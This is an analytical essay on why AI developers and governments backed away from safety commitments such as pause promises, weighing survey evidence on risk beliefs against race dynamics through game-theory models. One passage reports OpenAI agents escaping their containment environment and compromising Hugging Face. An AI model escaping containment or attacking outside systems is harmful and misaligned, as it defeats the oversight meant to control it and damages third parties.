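Somebody who has become less worried about AI may think that a catastrophe is less likely, that dangerous AI is further away, or that slowing down would do less good than they thought. These beliefs can change in opposite directions. If dangerous AI turns out to be 5 years away instead of 20, there is more reason to hurry with safety measures, even if the AI will be just as dangerous when it arrives. But there is also less time to prepare, which can make the measures more expensive. This was part of Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic's old security targets, so a company can drop a safety promise because it believes AI is advancing faster.

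How much a slowdown helps depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models losing control of AI as a hazard that adds up over time. If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.386 gives 75%. Part of the hazard comes with each step to a stronger model, regardless of how fast developers take it.

Suppose the steps account for the whole cumulative hazard of 1.386. If developers take an extra year and learn nothing, the probability of catastrophe is still 75%, and the catastrophe merely comes later. If each month with powerful AI also adds a hazard of 0.01, the extra year raises the probability to 78%. But if safety researchers use the year to make each step half as dangerous, the probability falls to 56%, even with the monthly hazard. Someone who expects little from safety research can therefore oppose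 a slowdown while believing that catastrophe is likely.

How much a slowdown reduces the risk also depends on whether others slow down. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 80% if everyone races and 6.7% if everyone pauses for two years. If only the leading developer pauses, picks the best moment and spends the time on safety, the probability is 29%. Pausing alone therefore achieves about 70% of the joint pause's reduction in risk, which happens to equal κ in the first section's example. If AI takes off half as fast, the figure is closer to 60%. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they suggest that beliefs about what slowing down would achieve can matter as much as beliefs about the danger.

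### What AI researchers said

The best-known measurements come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked participants to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers given in 2019 to a similar question.

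| Year | What participants estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad long-run outcome | – | 5% | – |
| 2019 | The same | – | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | The same | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | The same | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | The same | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2022 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
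| 2023 | The same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the general question fell by about a third, and the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In the example, a fall of that size would be enough to cancel the slowdown. But the medians did not change, and the answers to the more direct questions about extinction changed far too little to be meaningful with about 150 answers in 2022.

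A bigger problem is that the 2023 survey measures what researchers believed when companies and governments were making their promises, before the retreats. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and the Bletchley summit took place that November. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but as of October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

Beliefs about timing changed much more. In 2022, researchers collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047, and the date for automating every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. The two newer dates are about 70 years apart, which is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found that the wording of the question affected the answers. People who named a year for a given probability expected an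 even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. A change of a few percentage points between surveys is small by comparison, so surveys can only be compared if the wording stays the same.

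Grace and colleagues also came close to asking whether a slowdown would help. They asked respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes competition between projects from the question. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

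Researchers appear more cautious in later surveys. Tech Brew (2025) reports one in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes another in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The three surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the increase in caution may not be real. Still, they give no sign that researchers were losing interest in a slowdown while companies and governments were backing away from it.

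Most researchers may still not worry much about extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk did not make the top ten when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. However, a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% could still mention misinformation first.

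### Forecasters, audiences and officials

People with a proven record at forecasting have usually been less worried than specialists. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median "superforecaster" put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The two groups debated for months and few people changed their minds, so it would be a little surprising if company leaders' estimates had changed a lot without dramatic news.

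A study of whether beliefs changed should ask the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project of this kind, which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The project started too late to cover the first retreats, and its organisers have already had to correct their description of one result. Experts estimated that 23% of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, but the organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now uses the corrected wording.

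The choice of participants can affect survey results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same extinction question. The median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about AI causing human extinction are not a random sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection can also work the other way, because AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field's potential.

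Testing the updating explanation requires knowing both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a recent survey that measured both among 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. In the terms of the example, most of them thought p was already high enough to justify giving something up. The survey covers a single date, so it cannot show whether their estimates had risen or fallen, and their views may differ from the president's. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that American officials had generally stopped worrying.

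### What the retreating actors said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the leader whose risk estimate is easiest to follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10–25%, and in September 2025 he told a conference in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Five months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. His estimate may have varied in between, but there is no sign of the fall that an explanation based on changed beliefs would require. The same list puts Karnofsky at 50%, though its figures are rough because they are second-hand and mix several definitions of disaster.

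In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each reported, after testing, that one of their models might help somebody build weapons of mass destruction. These results did not prove that a catastrophe was likely, but they should have raised the estimated probability of one (p).

In defending version 3.0, Karnofsky said he did not think current systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to pause was about models more powerful than the current ones, so his statement doesn't show that p fell. People at the company often distinguish the risk from current models from the risk from future ones. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that "the risk from present models is low". In the same week of September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic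 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

After the retreats, people at AI companies expressed more alarm in public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Trump's executive order of June 2026, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear what form the risks would take and how to test for them. Now, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here", and he called for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a real risk that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Axios' *Labs are begging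 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Such statements are easy to make, and a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Most of the statements also came too late to show what anyone believed at the time of the retreat. But they do rule out the simplest explanation, that the companies looked into the danger, found it was small, and haven't worried about it since.

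Governments do not publish their own estimates of the risk, but they did commission a summary of the evidence. After the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts. The first full edition, published in January 2025, gave no overall probability and said that expert opinion on losing control of AI ranged from implausible to likely. It also said that one company had recently raised its rating of a model's biological risk from low to medium. By the following month, British ministers had postponed their AI bill. The second edition, in February 2026, reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A minister who read both editions could have concluded that the evidence was thin, but would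 have found it much harder to conclude that the risk had fallen.

### The case that the risk did fall

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have given the best-known argument for expecting less danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because people had to redesign the factories around it. They distinguish between what a model can do in a laboratory, the products people build on it, and the adoption of those products, which is slow. They argue that rapid progress in models therefore does not rapidly increase AI's power over the world, so there is time to notice problems and fix them.

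They also think safety should come from defences outside the model rather than from the model's own good behaviour. Whether an email is part of a fraud depends on facts the model does not have, so fraud is better stopped at the inbox or the bank. They would likewise defend against the later stages of a biological attack. On this view, slowing AI development adds little safety, so they prefer to make society more resilient.

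A few years without a disaster could also have reassured people. Suppose that in 2023 somebody thought there was a 30% chance that the coming models were very dangerous, and that if they were, there was a 50% chance of a visible disaster each year. After two years without one, that person should rationally lower the probability that the models are very dangerous to 0.3 × 0.25 / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7), or just under 10%. The same proportional fall would take the first section's p from 0.10 to about 0.03, enough to cancel the slowdown.

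But the quiet years are weaker evidence than this suggests. Almost nobody who wanted if-then commitments in 2023 expected the models of 2024 to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic had judged its own models to be below the dangerous level. If worried and relaxed people both expected two quiet years, getting them should not have changed either group's mind.

AI progress was also no slower than people worried about the risk had expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of forecasters. Half of them expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly about right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than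 human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of that, since their argument is about adoption, not test scores. The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to reconcile with their argument. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack did not depend on society adopting AI first. But this happened months after version 3.0, and a reasonable person could have held their view when most of the retreats took place.

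We lack evidence that the actors who retreated had come to believe the risk was lower. Narayanan and Kapoor thought others had overrated the danger from the start, not that it had fallen since 2023. Their essay appeared in April 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Britain had first delayed its bill. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it still recommended that the whole industry adopt the stricter safeguards, which would be strange if it no longer believed in the danger.

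### When tests stop giving answers

A failed test can be very informative, because a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen won't be much help to somebody who wants to grow one. A pass is less informative, because a novice with good instructions still has to carry out delicate work with real materials, and a written test does not measure that.

Anthropic describes its models as having reached a "zone of ambiguity" between these two situations. They pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not convincing evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic introduced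 its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it still lacked compelling evidence that this risk was high.

An actor can become less certain about the risk without becoming less worried. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any p between 0.05 and 0.20, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.125. The expected benefit of a slowdown depends only on that average, so it is still 12.5, against a cost of 8. An actor that used to be sure p was 0.125 and is now unsure therefore has no reason to back out.

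In practice, few people calculate averages, and much depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that must slow down unless it can show that p is below 0.08 will slow down throughout the ambiguous zone, while one that must slow down only once somebody shows that p is above 0.08 will not slow down there. Anthropic's old policy followed the first, more cautious rule. A company in the ambiguous zone that switches rules therefore changes whether it slows down, even if its estimate of the danger stays the same.

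Anthropic's own complaint was mainly about the difficulty of persuading others. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and rivals, but ambiguous results made a weak case for joint action. This difficulty is a reason to expect less from pausing alone, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

### What a high estimate would have cost

It is also easiest for people to believe what suits them in the ambiguous zone. Karnofsky reports that people at Anthropic knew the company's policy would require a pause or slowdown if they declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. That could do the company extreme damage and, he thought, would bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.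 He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

His testimony about the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, although he had some reason to stress the pressure, since he was using it to argue for a change he wanted. His view that nobody gave in to it is weaker evidence, because people who are biased toward a convenient conclusion seldom notice the bias.

The explanations are hardest to separate when an actor's p falls because a higher estimate would require a slowdown, rather than because the actor learned something, as assumed so far. Suppose a company's estimate slips from 0.10 to 0.07 because 0.10 would oblige it to stop work. The company will sincerely say that it updated its beliefs, but it did so because of what it would lose by slowing down. That loss may have seemed so large because of present bias or because rivals were close behind. A survey of the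 company's leaders would record this as belief updating, even if they answered honestly.

The way Anthropic handled doubt at different safety levels fits this worry. When it could not rule out that a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, it put them in place, and it later described the costs as reasonable. At the next level, where the same doubt could have led to a pause, it rewrote the policy before the question came up. But a company that calmly weighed costs against benefits would do the same, so the contrast is at most suggestive.

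Version 3.0 created a natural check by removing most of the penalty for a high risk estimate. If the penalty had been holding Anthropic's estimates down, they should then have risen. The company's leaders did sound more alarmed by the summer, but Mythos had arrived in the meantime, and it would have alarmed an unbiased company too.

### Beliefs that move too much

Economists have a way to test whether beliefs respond to something other than evidence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin start from the idea that people who learn things should, on average, become more certain. Someone whose estimate keeps swinging without settling is probably reacting to noise, or to what is convenient to believe.

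Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability they assign, so it is largest at 0.5 and zero when they are sure. For a rational person, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. To see why, let p₀ be today's belief and p₁ tomorrow's. A rational person cannot expect p₁ to be higher or lower than p₀ on average, since otherwise they should change their estimate today. The average of (p₁ − p₀)² therefore equals the average of p₁² minus p₀². The expected fall in uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀) minus the average of p₁(1 − p₁), equals the same amount.

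A company might put the probability that its models are dangerous at 0.3, lower it to 0.1 when a slowdown falls due, and raise it back to 0.3 afterwards. The movement in its belief is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Its uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the movement brought no overall fall in uncertainty, which looks bad.

But a rational company could have exactly this history. Suppose its first piece of news moves its estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 with probability ¾, or to 0.9 with probability ¼. If the estimate falls to 0.1, a second piece of news lowers it to 0 with probability ⅔ and otherwise returns it to 0.3. If the estimate rises to 0.9, the company learns nothing more.

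| History of the belief | How often it happens | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.1, then 0.3 | ¼ | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3, then 0.1, then 0 | ½ | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.3, then 0.9 | ¼ | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The averages must match, although no single history does. One rational company in four would follow the suspicious path. The company in the earlier example would also follow it if an incident came after the quiet years. Those years lowered the probability from 0.3 to just under 0.1, and an incident four times as likely with dangerous models as with safe ones would raise it back to 0.3.

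The suspicious pattern could be detected with enough histories. If histories vary as much as those in the table, it would take about 18 independent ones for an average excess of 0.08 to be larger than chance would normally produce. But there are fewer than 18 leading AI companies, and they respond to much of the same news.

The test can also miss estimates that were lowered for convenience. Suppose every company lowers its estimate for this reason and never raises it again. If they all go from 0.3 to 0.1, the movement is 0.04 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.12, so they fail the test because their estimates moved too little. But if they all go from 0.5 to 0.3, both figures are 0.04 and they pass. A simpler check is whether estimates fall on average when a slowdown comes due, which rational estimates should not do. This would catch both cases.

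A more practical problem is that the test assumes the risk itself doesn't change. A company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can fall because it has built better safeguards, even if it has neither learned anything new about a fixed risk nor deceived itself. The test would work better on narrow questions, such as whether a particular model can help a novice make a known pathogen. Anthropic's staff must have had opinions about that throughout 2025. If they wrote down dated probabilities, those would be better evidence than any of the surveys.

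## Whether competitors caused the retreat

A company can still believe AI is dangerous and back out of a slowdown because its rivals keep going. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in 2026, but any AI company could give it at any time, because they all have rivals. The reason is more believable if the company also did the other things competition would push it to do.

### Two companies and a slowdown

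Suppose companies A and B each face the choice from the first section. A company loses 8 by slowing down, and each company's expected loss from a disaster is 10. If both slow down, they remove the danger. If only one does, it removes a share κ of the danger, which benefits both companies. The table shows A's payoffs relative to a world in which neither slows down. B's payoffs are symmetric.

| A | B | A's payoff if κ = 0.1 | A's payoff if κ = 0.7 |
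|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Slows down | Carries on | 1 − 8 = −7 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| Carries on | Slows down | 1 | 7 |
| Carries on | Carries on | 0 | 0 |

When κ is 0.1, one careless company is enough to cause most of the danger. A does better by slowing down if B slows down (2 against 1) and by carrying on if B carries on (0 against −7). This is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company slows down only if it expects the other to.

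When κ is 0.7, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by carrying on, whether B carries on too (0 against −1) or not (7 against 2). The same is true for B, so both carry on and get 0 when each could have had 2.

More generally, A will join a slowdown by B if 10 × (1 − κ) is more than 8, which means κ is below 0.2. It will slow down alone if 10κ is more than 8, which means κ is above 0.8. Between these values, neither company slows down. Competition for customers makes a slowdown harder. If a company that carries on alone also takes customers worth more than 1 from the other, the assurance game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma too.

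A could promise to slow down if B does and to carry on otherwise. If B believes this, it must choose between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 0, so it slows down whatever the value of κ. A then has no reason to cheat in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would gain by waiting for B to slow down and then racing ahead, so B needs a way to detect and punish cheating. If B refuses to slow down, A loses nothing by having made the promise, so the promise is as safe for an insincere company as for a sincere one.

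If pausing alone could make the world less safe, as Anthropic argued, then κ is below zero. The companies are then in an assurance game, unless the commercial rewards for racing ahead are large. In that game, a company that believed Anthropic's argument should still have wanted to slow down together with its rivals. We would therefore expect it to make its promise conditional on its rivals slowing down too, rather than give up on slowing down.

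### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity toward each other ranges from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

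If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader whose lead is zero takes no precautions. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader doesn't need to cut its safety further.

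If dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability, and enmity is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, and five teams have an 83% chance. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for two teams to 42%. With enmity back at 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, have a 50% chance. These numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions, and real companies compete over a long series of models instead of a single prize. But we can still check the result about leads.

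*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies whether pledges help. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Working safely is slower and more expensive, but a developer that wins by working unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two developers are better off overall taking the risk when the probability of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without outside pressure. Between those values, both would be better off if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because developers in the simulation copy whoever is doing well.

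Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a safety pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and a developer that breaks it can be slowed down as punishment. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks freely. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, work safely if the other developer signed too, take risks if it didn't, and punish cheats. Where punishing others set the punisher back a lot, combining pledges with punishment led to much less unsafe work than punishment alone. Where punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and then cheated.

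AI companies could break their own pledges without any such penalty. The model also leaves out harm to everyone except the developers. At the first section's 10% chance of disaster, racing would be the better choice in the model, because the only harm from a disaster is that the winner loses its prize. Counting the harm to everyone else would make safety worthwhile at much lower probabilities of disaster.

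If competition caused the retreats, we would expect four things:

- Companies retreat soon after a rival makes an advance.
- Companies with a long lead retreat less.
- Companies rewrite their promises to depend on what their rivals do.
- Companies support limits that bind everyone, because such limits would raise their payoff from 0 to 2.

### DeepSeek and the calendar

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. In mathematics and programming, it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had fully launched only the month before. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, so R1 put pressure on at least one company's schedule.

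| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its escape clause |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump takes office |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind says its adoption of safeguards may depend on other companies; Karnofsky starts his campaign at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about less careful rivals |
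| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its protection against insiders, then puts its ASL-3 safeguards into effect |

Three leading companies weakened or qualified a promise within four months of R1's release, which fits the first prediction. But R1 came out on the day Trump took office and cancelled Biden's AI order, so a company that retreated that spring may have been responding to a new competitor, to a government that no longer wanted restrictions, or to both. Google DeepMind had another reason to revise its framework in February, because the companies that signed up in Seoul had promised to finish their frameworks by the Paris summit.

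The order of events at Anthropic partly contradicts the idea that pressure from R1 caused the retreat. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its rules because of a rival only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund trace how the second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. This change made Anthropic's promise more dependent on rivals, but it came three months before R1. Anthropic then adopted its most expensive safeguards so far four months after R1, when the pressure should have been greater.

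Coincidence is also likely in such a crowded industry. If rivals release an important model every two months, half of all days fall within a month after a release. A retreat soon after a competitor's release is therefore only weak evidence that the release caused it.

### How much time a lead can buy

Leads were short at the time of the retreats. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model in a popular ranking based on users' votes fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, and nobody can convert a lead in users' votes into months with much confidence.

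A company that is eight months ahead can slow down for up to eight months before a rival catches up, which is enough time for better testing or a delayed release. It is far too little time to protect a model's weights from theft by states, which Karnofsky thought could require a pause of several years. Competition therefore explains fairly well which promises Anthropic kept in 2026. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could run without falling behind and dropped the ones that could have used up any plausible lead.

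However, the promises that took longest to carry out were also the most expensive, so a company with no rivals might have dropped the same ones. A better test would compare companies with long and short leads over their rivals, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. That comparison can't be made for 2025 because none of the companies that retreated had a long lead.

### What the new clauses allow

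The third prediction fits best. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wrote their rivals into their policies, although they did so in different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another company develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

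The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if people can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, since OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm (a lower κ), but not because it is losing customers (a higher c). R1 could have triggered the clause only if OpenAI had confirmed that the model was dangerous as well as popular. OpenAI did mention the growing number of leading AI developers in the same document, but as a reason to share its safety work.

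The last condition also makes it harder for companies to push each other into lowering their standards. If every company had this clause and obeyed it, none could lower its standards first, because it would need a less careful rival to justify doing so. But a single company without such a clause could lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI, for example, would only have to remain slightly more careful than that company. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

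Anthropic set out its new promises about competitors in an appendix to version 3.0. The first two apply only to models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
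| It has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed |
| A rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival cannot show that its models are safe | No delay |

The first row resembles the result from Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead increases safety. The second row is a conditional pledge like A's. The last row is an inference, because Anthropic makes no promise for that case. That case is probably the most likely, and both models predict that companies would race in it.

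The wording matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival was being careless. Now it has to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that all its close rivals are careful. If it can't tell which situation it is in, which it admits will often be the case, it would have had to pause under the old rule but can continue under the new one. Karnofsky thinks this part of the policy has little effect, good or bad, and mainly signals intentions.

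An insincere company would like conditional promises too, since it could always find a rival to blame. But if Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead despite a high risk across the industry, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. These obstacles are modest, but a company that wanted only an excuse would have had little reason to create them.

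### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma should each be willing to give up nearly 2 for a rule that binds both. A company that never wanted to slow down should oppose such a rule, or at least do nothing to bring it about.

In version 3.0, Anthropic recommended that outside bodies decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also recommended that countries coordinate their rules and spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This last recommendation makes it a little less likely that Anthropic was trying to burden its smaller competitors, though its most serious rivals are large.

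*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five parts of the proposal, including independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails. Altman had already said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

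Race pressure would lead us to expect these proposals, but Amodei made them late, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Soon after version 3.0 came out, Williams and Freund wrote that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. A company also risks little by calling for limits that the government is unlikely to impose. In September 2026 Axios quoted the US Treasury's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Companies' positions on actual bills would be better evidence, since the bills could have become law.

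### Was the race worse than expected?

The most serious objection to competition as an explanation is that everybody could already see the race in 2023. Competition therefore explains a later retreat only if it turned out to be worse than the company had expected.

When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it considered what a developer should do if its rivals carried on. It suggested that the developer might keep going if it believed those rivals were creating an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to stop them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was stricter than METR's proposal because its exception was much narrower.

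Anthropic hoped its policy would set an example, and on paper, at least, it did. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. Anthropic could still have learned that its rivals would not act on their promises when doing so became expensive. But Karnofsky did not expect any leading company to slow down much by itself because of such a policy, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of his main hopes, so he had little to be disappointed about.

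DeepSeek is another possible surprise. R1 showed that a company outside the few American leaders could come close to them, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Yet in his January essay Amodei described the low cost of DeepSeek's models as roughly in line with existing trends. He was defending American export controls on AI chips, which many people thought DeepSeek had discredited, so he had a reason to play down the surprise. Even so, Anthropic can hardly cite DeepSeek as a surprise in 2026 when its chief executive said in 2025 that it was roughly what people could have expected.

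But the surprise did not have to be large. In the version of the game where κ is 0.7, suppose A believes that B will follow its example with probability q and carry on otherwise. A gets 2 if B follows and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected value of slowing down is 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, which is positive if q is above one third. If A lowered its estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected value would fall from 0.2 to −0.1, and A would retreat. Outsiders would probably never notice such a small change in A's opinion of its rivals. The objection therefore doesn't rule out competition as a cause, but the explanation then depends on a change in belief for which there is little direct evidence.

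### A danger that had not yet arrived

In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept the sentence in version 3.4 that July. If that was true, competitors had not yet forced Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic's reply, that the situation was likely enough to prepare for, is reasonable up to a point, since a company can change its plans because of something it expects. The sentence is also weaker evidence against competition than it seems, because the feared situation can arise only if some developer pauses while the others carry on. If every developer is too worried about its rivals to pause, that situation will never arise, however intense the race becomes.

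But the reply doesn't explain why Anthropic had to remove the promise. Its escape clause already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival passed a danger threshold, so it could have kept the promise and waited. Williams and Freund think that using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even if this was untrue. Karnofsky expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would set a bad example for other companies. Both are sensible reasons to rewrite the policy early, but they concern how the clause would work rather than anything a rival had done. Competition can explain why Anthropic did not want to pause alone better than it can explain why the company gave up the promise before it had to choose.

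### A rival that would welcome the pause

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma and quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who says they must coordinate to survive. Karnofsky strongly disagrees that the dilemma fits. He expects some rivals to welcome a pause as an opportunity, and thinks it would probably even help them raise money and hire people.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather slow down together than race, but Karnofsky's rival would rather race. Suppose the rival, B, doesn't believe in the danger at all. B still loses 8 by slowing down and gains nothing in return, so a joint slowdown is worth −8 to B and racing is worth 0. If A promises to slow down whenever B does, B keeps racing. B would slow down only if someone enforced a rule or evidence changed its mind about the danger.

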